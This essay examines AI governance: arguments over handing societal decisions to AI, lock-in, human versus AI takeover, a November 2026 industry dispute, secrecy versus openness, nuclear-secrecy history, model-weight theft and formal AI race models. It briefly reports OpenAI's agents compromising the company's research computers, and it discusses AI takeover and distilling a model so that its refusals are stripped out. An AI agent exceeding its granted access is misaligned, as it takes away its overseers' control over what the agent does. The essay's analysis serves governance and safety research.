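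AI rule could be worse than autocracy in one respect. Ball cites the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them, since they need many people to cooperate. Automated police and tax collection could remove that need.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that giving people a veto over a wiser AI makes no more sense than giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. This is convincing where everyone agrees on the goal, since a patient who wants to get well gains nothing by overruling the correct dose of a drug. But politics is often about what the goal should be. If one friend wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, the better map-reader has no special right to choose.

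Bentham's Bulldog would answer that AI systems may be better at choosing goals too, because there may be moral truths that they can discover. If there are none, the essay proposes that AI systems act as a parliament of the views people would reach after careful reflection. A theory that half of people would end up supporting would get half the seats. But a reader who voted for Brexit complained that people keep explaining his vote to him and always get it wrong, and he doubted that even a superintelligence could infer his values from it. To deal with this problem, AI systems would have to keep asking people what they wanted, and people whose answers were heeded would still have something like a vote.

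### Lock-in and handing back

Lock-in, which means fixing values or institutions so that later generations cannot change them, is a danger whether or not people keep the final say. Bentham's Bulldog asks readers to imagine the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. If people today locked in their own values, they might do the same. Without lock-in, values would drift, probably towards whatever spreads most efficiently, and the future would still look alien. Bentham's Bulldog therefore denies that human rule would preserve human values, and prefers drift guided by careful reflection.

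AI could make lock-in much easier, whoever was in charge. Egyptian priests died, and their successors misread or rejected what they had been taught. But someone could copy software exactly, keep it running, and set it to enforce the same laws in a thousand years. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants AI systems to worry about lock-in, and notes that current models seem more concerned about it than most people are. The essay also suggests that if handoff happens early, there should be a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, for people to take power back.

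Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that handing power to AI is irreversible by arguing that human rule can be irreversible too, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. But one reason it is riskier to start with AI in charge than with people is that people can hand over power whenever a suitable system exists, but can take it back only if the system lets them, since a legal process can't force a far more capable government to obey.

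The essay's own numbers also support waiting. Suppose a good handoff is worth 100, a bad one is worth nothing and permanent human rule is worth 1. Even a reckless handoff with a 2% chance of going well would then be worth 2, twice as much as never handing over. But if the chance of success is 50% now and fifty years of testing would raise it to 95%, waiting would raise the expected value from 50 to 95, and fifty years is almost nothing compared with the billions of years ahead. Waiting would be worse only if the chance of something ruining the future in the meantime were above about 47%.

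Someone who expects a rival country to build a hostile superintelligence within five years might believe the risk is that high. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that people who resist handoff now may never agree to it later. Still, the essay is about whether to hand over control, not when, and its arguments are much stronger on whether.

Some people hope that AI systems would return power voluntarily. Well-meaning systems might take charge during an emergency, such as a dangerous race between countries, and hand decisions back once it had passed. They might also decide that human rule is safer in some ways. For example, a thief who stole a governing system's weights could run copies of it in private and practise manipulating them, which nobody can do with a human minister.

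People would then have to be able to take the decisions back. Suppose a finance ministry approves AI-written budgets for twenty years, and the job of writing them then returns to people. The ministry still has its legal powers and a full staff, but the officials who used to bargain with other departments have retired, and their successors have only ever reviewed finished drafts. They can spot a strange figure, but they have never had to decide, under a deadline, whether to fund a hospital or a bridge.

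Keeping the institutions is therefore not enough. People learn to judge difficult work largely by doing it, and the hard decisions are often the first ones worth giving to AI. The resulting loss of skill is difficult to notice, because reviewers can go on sounding competent long after they could have done the work themselves. The problem is worse when AI does the work well, since no failure exposes the lost skill and practice looks like a waste of money. The finance ministry could write every third budget without AI and put it into effect. The country would sometimes get a worse budget, but officials would still be able to take the job back.

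### Which humans?

"Human control" can mean control by a parliament, a company's board or a dictator, and some forms of it might be worse than rule by AI. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson thinks it could plausibly be worse for a person to use AI to seize control of the world than for AI systems to seize it themselves.

Davidson's argument depends on what we could infer about the new ruler from each kind of takeover. A person who seized the world would be atypical, since most people would never try. An AI takeover would mainly be evidence that developers had failed to make the system corrigible (willing to accept correction). They might have done better at giving it good values, although failure at one suggests some trouble with the other. He describes today's AI systems as humble, cooperative and kind, traits most people would not attribute to the average dictator.

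Readers raised strong objections. One accepted the argument only if alignment turns out to be easy, because companies increasingly train models by rewarding results, which may produce models with much worse values than today's. Another pointed out that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, while a misaligned AI could have any goal, including many that would lead to human extinction.

A third thought that people could recover from a human takeover more easily, because a dictator can die or have a change of heart. Davidson's supporters reply that a dictator with superintelligent advisers would ask them how to stay in power, and perhaps how to live forever. Even so, AI takeover still looks like the greater danger, because extinction is the one outcome that certainly can't be undone. Some readers thought Davidson's own arguments pointed that way, noting that he wrote only "might" in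 his title.

The comparison is between two takeovers, so it gives no reason to prefer AI rule to a working democracy. It does show that keeping a human in charge is not enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He warned that people could lose control of the future to AI and that extraordinary power could collect in too few hands.

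Anyone who can change a governing AI can in effect govern. Bentham's Bulldog proposes to prevent power grabs by requiring models from several companies to agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. One of Forethought's readers objected that companies and states can rewrite the AI systems they control. Bentham's Bulldog answered that a system they controlled would presumably not be virtuous. The reader replied that they could make it virtuous to encourage people to give it power, and then seize control of the system. That reply is convincing, because a system could be perfectly virtuous until its owner retrained it.

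Making the system impossible for anyone to alter would stop a single company or government from changing it, but it would also stop people from correcting its mistakes. To avoid both problems, people would have to share the power to change it, so that enough of them could do so together but no company or government could do so alone. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* recounts a CBS interview in which Amodei suggested something in this direction. He said he was worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, and proposed some form of joint governance by democratically elected governments. The article objects that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such systems at all, and that nobody has voted on that.

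### The dispute of November 2026

These questions became a public dispute in November 2026. Early in the month, Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He called the promise that AI will cure cancer "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing "all agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* adds that Wang thought a better future was possible, but probably only if the whole industry left its "default path".

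Neither man named Anthropic, but *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, connected their remarks to the company. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should, as long as it does so safely. The article also described an old product slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that called the company's vision a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

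Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei told the New York Times that people would really want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", although society would need time to adapt. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people. That year he also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using values derived from human ones.

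Amodei answered the same day. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, in which he calls handing over governance "a terrible idea" and says legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. He accuses Axios of confusing governance with the more ordinary case of an AI system doing a whole task by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

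He expects that kind of automation to save many lives, but he would consider limits where AI builds its own successors or puts people out of work too fast, and he urges caution about relying on AI for alignment research. He also thinks people will want to keep some activities for themselves even if AI does them better. He says rival companies repeat slogans about human control while selling similar products and facing the same trade-offs. Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

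Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but some tasks involve governing. Braking for a pedestrian is life-critical, and everyone agrees on the goal. Suppose an AI system decides which of thirty patients get a hospital's ten ventilators. This is also a single life-critical task, but the system must choose between saving the youngest patients and saving those most likely to recover, and people disagree about that choice for moral reasons. Amodei doesn't mention his February remark in his post, so it's unclear which life-critical cases he meant. The economy he described in 2024 looks more like governing than like a task, although he presented it only as a possibility.

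Commentators disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements and doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Neither can show what Amodei privately thinks. His denial also doesn't contradict Mills's report, which was about some of Amodei's employees.

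People who merely expect a handover are also easily mistaken for people who want one. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who saw a handover as humanity's only future after superintelligence. He said it was not his preferred outcome, only better than everyone dying. Ball calls the widespread expectation that human primacy will end *The Silent Consensus*, and told Axios that the people who hold it don't always think it is good. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but that is one person's impression, not a survey.

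Mowshowitz's harsher complaint is that none of the companies has a stable plan for avoiding a handover while building superintelligence, even though most of their leaders know the public doesn't want one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trusted AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz points out that this would require limiting the pace of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set the limit. He concludes that every alternative to handover except not building superintelligence is at least as bad. Aguirre's answer is also not to build it.

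### Trust too early, decisions too late

Kokotajlo predicts that leaders will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. The first part is easy to believe, because a company under pressure from competitors can hand over trust gradually, without announcing it, by letting agents write its security software or help train its next model. OpenAI had already given its agents the means to compromise its research computers when it learned in July that they had done so.

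Leaders are more likely to notice when they give up decisions. A president who lets an AI system negotiate a treaty loses prestige as well as work, and after the November quarrel few politicians would want to defend the choice. Leaders might therefore keep making decisions long after a trustworthy system could make better ones. If such a system recommended closing the airports on Monday to stop an epidemic, and the cabinet argued until Friday, people would die because of the delay.

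There are reasons to doubt the second half of the prediction. Kokotajlo himself stopped choosing file structures as soon as it was convenient, and users of AI assistants already seem to follow complete scripts for personal decisions. Leaders are busy too, and they could start approving whatever a system proposed while still holding the meetings and signing the orders, handing over decisions early without losing prestige. As for trust, developers do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it restricted where its staff could run Astra.

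The two mistakes also do harm in different circumstances. If the systems are secretly disloyal, trusting them early is catastrophic, and slow human decisions offer no protection. If they are loyal, early trust does no harm, but slow human decisions lead to deaths. Nobody can yet tell which case applies. A government that can overrule its impatient officials on only one issue should therefore keep AI systems out of the networks that control its weapons, even if that means letting AI draft its treaties.

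## The case for secrecy: keeping careless teams behind

A government can keep AI out of its own weapons networks, but it cannot make a foreign government do the same. Similarly, a company can test its models for months and still suffer if a careless rival builds an equally strong system and skips the tests. Some researchers have therefore argued that careful developers should keep their work secret, so that careless ones stay too far behind to do much harm.

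### What a developer can keep secret

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of openness. A developer can be open about its source code, its scientific findings, its data, its safety techniques, what its systems can do, or what it plans to do with them. Each kind also comes in degrees. For example, Bostrom mentions that a lab could be more open than any is now by installing always-on webcams. The list should also include the weights of a trained model and the existence of the project.

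Secrecy about methods means withholding code, algorithms, data and weights, while secrecy about progress means withholding how capable one's systems are, or that a project exists. A developer can choose either without the other. When Anthropic told the public about Model 2 but kept the model to itself, it was keeping its methods secret while being open about its progress. A laboratory could instead publish every algorithm it invents without mentioning that it has used them to train a model that can hack into banks. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, hid both its methods and its progress.

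The case for secrecy is mostly about methods. A rival who obtains the weights of a company's model can run it the same day, while one who only hears that the model can design vaccines still has to build its own. News of progress matters too, partly because it affects how hard rivals race. Researchers have studied this effect with formal models of races.

Bostrom makes exceptions to the argument for secrecy. He thinks that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also favours openness about goals, because competitors who like a project's aims have less reason to race against it.

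### Why open methods could make AI less safe

Bostrom first argues that openness would create more serious competitors. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front when somebody is about to build the first superintelligent system.

Bostrom expects that among enough close competitors, at least one will be willing to skip safeguards. Suppose each team has a one in ten chance of being that reckless, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is reckless is then 27% with three teams, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty. The one in ten is an invented figure, but the chance rises with the number of teams for any figure above zero. Twenty teams would also find it harder than three to agree to be careful, because more teams would have to trust one another.

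The argument's last premise is that a leading developer needs a long enough lead to be careful. If the control work takes six months, as in Bostrom's example, a developer nine months ahead can have a safe system three months before its rival has any system. If the developer had published its methods, its lead might have been only three months, too short for the control work. A long lead would also let it accept a slower, safer system until it found better safeguards.

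Published methods might also spread mistakes. Bostrom argues that if AI developers all build on the same code, their systems may all have the same flaw. This is his reply to people who hope that many AI systems of similar ability would keep one another in check.

The argument also has to assume that being first with a safe system makes people safer. Even with the nine-month lead, the careless rival finishes its unsafe system three months after the safe one. The careful developer, or a government working with it, must stop the rival in those three months or use them to protect people from what the rival builds. Bostrom suggests that a leader might use the time to arrange enough global coordination to keep dangerous systems from being launched. That is a lot to achieve in three months, and secrecy about methods does not make it easier.

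Developers may not need to be secret yet. Bostrom thinks that if dangerous AI is far off, most of their current work would spread before it arrives even if they kept it secret, so they could publish early and stop later. OpenAI did something like this. It made openness part of its name in 2015, and its co-founder Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. By 2018 it was predicting in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported. Its leading models are now closed. But people often want openness so that no single group can keep the benefits of AI for itself, and a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not really promised them that.

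### Why secrecy favours large teams

In a footnote, Bostrom gives a small model of how secrecy affects who wins, which he describes as too simple to be realistic. Building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, the chance that a lone researcher has found a particular idea is

p = 1 − e^(−r·y)

A group of *n* researchers who share everything with one another finds ideas *n* times as fast, so its chance of having found that idea is

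q = 1 − e^(−r·n·y)

Success requires all *k* ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability p^k and the group with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. If r·y is 0.1 and the group has ten members, p is 9.5% and q is 63%.

| Key ideas needed | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
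| 2 | 0.91% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.086% | 25% | 293 times |

If success requires one idea, a group of ten has less than ten times a lone researcher's chance of succeeding, because several members may find the same idea. If it requires three, the lone researcher has to find them all, while three different members of the group can find one each.

If the lone researcher and the group instead publish every idea as soon as they find it, the eleven people work as if they were a single group, and whoever finds the last idea builds the system. Together they have a 30% chance of finding all three ideas, and each of them is equally likely to find the last. The lone researcher's chance of winning rises from 0.086% to 2.7%, about 31 times as high, while the group's chance rises only from 25% to 27%.

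So openness helps most those who are furthest behind, and a careful group has good reason to stop publishing if the lone researcher is reckless. But the larger team in the model need not be the more careful one. If a careful group of ten faces a careless team of fifty, the fifty have a 98% chance of finding all three ideas in the same period without any help, and their secrecy keeps the ten from catching up. Secrecy favours whoever has the most researchers, which may be a government weapons programme or the company with the richest investors. As AI agents do more of the research, it may favour whoever can afford to run the most agents.

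The model also assumes that progress depends on ideas. If it depends on computing power instead, publishing an algorithm does little for a lone researcher who can't afford the chips. Bostrom thinks openness would then give more influence to people who are already rich and powerful, since they can buy computers.

### Physicists who tried to keep a secret

All of this assumes that secrets last long enough to matter. Nuclear physics is the best-documented test of that assumption. Scientists made the first attempt at secrecy there, before any government was much involved.

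In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more atoms. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the response as cool. British physicists disliked secrecy in science, and they thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard was then considering.

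News that uranium atoms can split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject quiet, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

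Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the main competitor. By his own account, in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that nobody should publish if splitting uranium released neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. He wrote that he might send a cable later. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own experiments and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published the discovery that uranium does release neutrons.

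The Columbia physicists had made the same discovery independently and were holding their papers back. Szilard wanted to keep withholding them. He argued that Joliot would have to agree, because the Americans could read the French results while the French couldn't read the American ones. Leading British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed to go along, and the editor of the main American physics journal was in on the plan, which left only the French to persuade.

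Joliot's team refused for several reasons. They believed in the international fellowship of science and doubted that a bomb was close. They might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if somebody else published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, or that papers passed privately between four countries would stay out of Germany. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, concludes that the attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused. A group of AI companies that agreed to stop publishing would face the same temptations, and one company with something to gain from publishing could undo the agreement.

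Physicists did manage to censor themselves fairly completely by the middle of 1940. But Weart's list of what they had and hadn't published by then shows that the published facts were enough for good physicists to take the next step on their own. Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each worked out that a nuclear reactor was possible if they could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, though nobody had published this.

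Secrecy worked better for less obvious results. Weart credits two other unpublished discoveries to one country each. One was that reactors can make plutonium, which led to the Nagasaki bomb. The other was that enough of the rare form of uranium could be separated for a bomb, which led to the Hiroshima bomb. In the spring of 1940 Fermi's group also found that graphite, a form of carbon, makes a good moderator. Szilard wanted to withhold the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, and a senior colleague sided with Szilard. A measurement by the physicist Walther Bothe had made graphite look unsuitable in Germany, and researchers there gave it up. Withholding the American result may therefore have helped keep them from a cheap route to a reactor. This is about the best example supporters of secrecy could ask for, but secrecy worked partly because the rival had already made a mistake that publication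 would have corrected.

Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb, so for much of the war the Americans had little competition in the race to build one. *Are you really in a race?* treats the stories of Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, as cautionary tales for AI. It advises finding out whether a race exists and being wary when people insist on secrecy.

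### What spies took, and what they couldn't take

The government enforced secrecy once the Manhattan Project was under way, but the project still leaked. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two different people supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. The second copy made an American trick unlikely, which mattered because the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if their first test failed. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a replica of the one dropped on Nagasaki (Fortune, 2023).

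The Manhattan Project's efforts to catch spies were hampered because several agencies shared the job, and it needed talent too badly to be selective. The two most important spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, acted mainly from conviction. Hall, who was 19, told a Soviet agent that he wanted to protect the Soviet Union from blackmail at the peace conference. People who work on AI may have comparable motives, including nationalism and a belief that software should be open to everyone. Private companies also face spies who want money.

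Five days after the Hiroshima bombing, the American government deliberately disclosed a good deal about the bomb project by publishing an official account, the Smyth Report. It hoped to satisfy the public's right to know and to make clear what former staff could and couldn't discuss. The report left out important details, but Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new workers. It showed them which approaches might work and, by its omissions, some that probably wouldn't. Secrecy about progress is therefore harder to separate from secrecy about methods than it looks, because a rival who knows what succeeded can avoid the dead ends.

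*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* nevertheless concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spies. Even with spies, the Soviets took four years after Hiroshima. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing uranium and plutonium in enormous plants, which spies could not steal. Four years is far longer than the six months in Bostrom's example, so a leader with a comparable advantage in AI would have time to be careful despite the leaks.

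AI companies probably can't count on anything like four years. The nearest equivalent to the plants is the computing power needed to train a model. A thief who takes the weights skips the training, so the theft is more like stealing a finished bomb than stealing its design.

Stolen knowledge can also weaken controls on materials. The Western Allies had bought up the world's best uranium ore, leaving the Soviets with poor ore. Separating bomb-grade uranium from it would have been slow and expensive, but it was good enough for making plutonium, and the Soviets learned from the stolen design how to turn plutonium into a bomb. A country that limits a rival's supply of chips faces the same risk, since a stolen method that needs fewer chips would help the rival a great deal.

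### How AI secrets get out

The most valuable secret is probably a model's weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect them from determined states without government help. In 2024, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* claimed that the leading American laboratories could barely defend themselves against amateurs with ready-made hacking tools, let alone China's intelligence service. Companies have since tightened security, and Anthropic put off training a model while it did so. But in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents got into its research computers, which raises doubts about whether the company could keep out professional spies.

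*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. The theft of weights or algorithms was among the most common events across the games. Often one side led in AI research and the other in hacking, and a theft in the last round could wipe out the research lead at once. Players also made agreements to slow down and then secretly broke them.

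The games can't show how often thefts would succeed in reality. The rules gave each team a score for hacking and settled many attacks with dice, so theft was a move the designers had provided. Most sessions also included people who work on AI or were training to, and the lessons are the recollections of the three people who ran them. The games are better evidence about motives, because people playing governments and companies usually tried to steal when they had the chance.

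Some knowledge is harder to steal because nobody has written it down, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running. A rival can still acquire it by hiring the researcher. How useful a stolen algorithm is also depends on what drives AI progress. According to the scaling hypothesis, current techniques will produce transformative AI once developers make the models large enough. If that is right, stolen algorithms matter less than money and chips, though even the hypothesis's supporters admit that large models need a lot of fine adjustment that outsiders would have to rediscover.

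A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It might ask the stronger model a million questions and train its own on the answers until the two respond in much the same way. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Since the rival chooses which answers to use, it can leave out every refusal to help with something dangerous.

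Distillation is a problem for the case for secrecy because it copies a model using the answers it gives customers. A company can ban distillation in its terms of service, close suspicious accounts and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but customers have to see the answers they are paying for. The only complete protection is not to sell the model. Anthropic's decision to keep Model 2 in-house would prevent distillation, whatever its reasons, but a company that kept all its best models in-house would lose the income that pays for the next one.

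Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any developer has a lead worth protecting. In November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released their strongest public models within ten days of one another. Release dates are a poor measure of ability, but these give no reason to think that one of the three is nine months ahead. Staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI describe unreleased models that are far stronger, so the real gap between the two could be large or tiny. If the true lead is one month, secrecy would have to add more than five months to it for the leader to do Bostrom's control work and still finish first.

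### Secrecy can protect careless teams too

Any developer can justify secrecy by believing that it is the careful one. Bostrom remarks in another footnote that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and concerned with safety whether or not they are. Secrecy protects a careless company in the lead as much as a careful one, and the careful companies behind it lose the chance to catch up. The case for secrecy therefore depends on knowing who is ahead and how they behave, which secrecy makes harder to find out.

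If the leading company finds an easy way to detect when a model is lying, keeping this safety method secret gains the company little and puts everyone else in more danger, because even a reckless team might use an easy method. The decision to share is harder when the same discovery could also make models more capable. The *2018 Update* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, illustrates the difference with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how far rounding errors could have thrown off a computer's result. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it gives a careless programmer no new capabilities. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own work would resemble.

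Better security for model weights could even make countries race harder. If two countries know that the loser can steal the winner's model within a month, neither has much reason to skip safety work for a month's lead. If theft were impossible, the winner might keep its lead for years, so both countries would have more to gain from winning and more to fear from losing.

This objection has some merit, but not enough to justify leaving model weights unprotected. A thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards, and a leading developer that expects a theft can't count on staying ahead while it works on control. The incentive to race would grow only if governments believed the weights were secure, and they currently have good reason to doubt that.

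Efforts to stop spies can also harm the projects they protect. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recommends that people who care about safety oppose spying whichever company it benefits, because spying shrinks the leader's margin and makes competitors more hostile. But the essay also warns that secrecy may make AI systems more opaque, and that strict measures may drive scientists out of conscientious projects. Bostrom notes that the best young researchers like to publish because publishing builds their reputations. A careful laboratory that searches bags and forbids publication could lose them to a careless one without those rules.

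### The laboratory that stopped publishing

MIRI is the clearest example of an organisation choosing secrecy for safety. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because publishing them would specifically help safety.

Fear of helping careless developers was only part of MIRI's reason for secrecy. MIRI wanted to find new foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the start. Its researchers knew that an idea about how minds work might help someone build a more powerful and less safe system ten years later, and they found that they were avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for this danger. At closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely. Secrecy let them explore ideas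 before deciding whether to publish them.

MIRI also doubted that outsiders would lose much by not seeing its notes, which it compared to the laboratory journals of the physicist Michael Faraday. Those journals were full of insight but hard to use until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Explaining half-finished ideas would take time, and MIRI thought time was short.

It expected to have more trouble hiring people, raising money and getting useful criticism from outside, and to no longer speed up the work of others who cared about the same problems. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for one organisation to try the policy, if only to show the rest of the field what happened.

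We can't learn much from the result. Two years later, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, a hard subject or a mistaken theory, and he didn't blame secrecy. Outside critics might have noticed a mistaken theory sooner, but they might also have wasted the researchers' time. Nobody outside MIRI can judge whether the unpublished ideas were dangerous enough to be worth hiding.

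MIRI had never treated secrecy as sufficient. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in 2017, and MIRI released it in 2022 (Yudkowsky, 2022). The discussion beneath it quotes MIRI's strategy from the same period. MIRI hoped that an adequate project would gain a large enough lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. Such a project would need strong security and closed research, as well as trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, people who habitually look for what could go wrong, enough resources, and a heavy emphasis on alignment. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions. Yudkowsky's standard gives no reason to want a company to win if it has only the security and the closed research.

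MIRI published the draft partly because it had become less sure of its plan and thought franker discussion would help. Yudkowsky had also come to doubt that a lead would be enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he argues that a few cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building a lethal system "3 months or 2 years later". If he is right, the careful developer in Bostrom's example gains very little from its nine-month lead, and a four-year lead might not help much more.

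By January 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until scientists understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of "malicious or incautious actors". It still wanted to keep careless teams from building dangerous AI, but it now hoped to do so through a public treaty that would also bind the careful teams.

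## What race models say about hiding progress

A treaty binding both careful and careless teams would probably require each team to let the others check its progress. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to develop AI mathematically, found that teams can take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. The model covers only secrecy about progress. Its teams can't copy one another's methods, so the model can't settle whether developers should publish their code.

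### A race in which carelessness helps

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

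Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and its rival has 1.0. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, the stronger team wins by 0.3 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 10%. But the weaker team could cut its safety level to 0.6, score 0.4 and win, which raises the risk to 40%. The stronger team could then cut its own safety level, and so on.

The value of μ determines how much a team can improve its chances by being careless. Dropping every precaution always adds one point to a team's score. That is enough for any team to overtake any other if μ is 0.5, but if μ is 10, ability nearly always decides the race.

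A team's willingness to take risks also depends on how much it minds losing. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then find the Nash equilibrium for three states of knowledge. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone.

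### What each team chooses

Under no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*, and the cut gains it ε*se*/μ on average. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races the extra danger costs it ε, an average loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting where the gain equals the loss:

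s = μ/(en), or complete safety if this is more than 1.

Under private information, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. With two teams, the abler one wins, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability *x*/μ, and cutting safety by ε costs it ε*x*/μ. That is very little for a weak team, which seldom wins and so seldom suffers from its own carelessness. The gain is at least twice the earlier ε*se*/μ, because it is now divided by 1 − *s*′, where *s*′ is how fast safety rises with capability. (Abler rivals are also more careful, which bunches the scores together, so a small cut overtakes more of them.) Setting the two equal gives *se* = *x*(1 − *s*′), and the rule that satisfies it is

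s = x/(1 + e), or complete safety if this is more than 1.

With *n* teams, the divisor becomes *en* − *e* + 1.

Under public information, every team knows every capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety of *s*. The second team can win only with a safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to chase if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety that keeps the second team from chasing:

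s = Δ/e, or complete safety if this is more than 1.

At an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70% risk of disaster in order to stay ahead.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might draw gives these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
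| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

### Why knowing about a rival can hurt or help

In the race where *e* is 1 and μ is 3, suppose two very able teams have capabilities of 2.8 and 2.7. If each knows only its own capability, each thinks it is probably well ahead, and both choose complete safety. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.1 behind, cuts its safety to 0.1, and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

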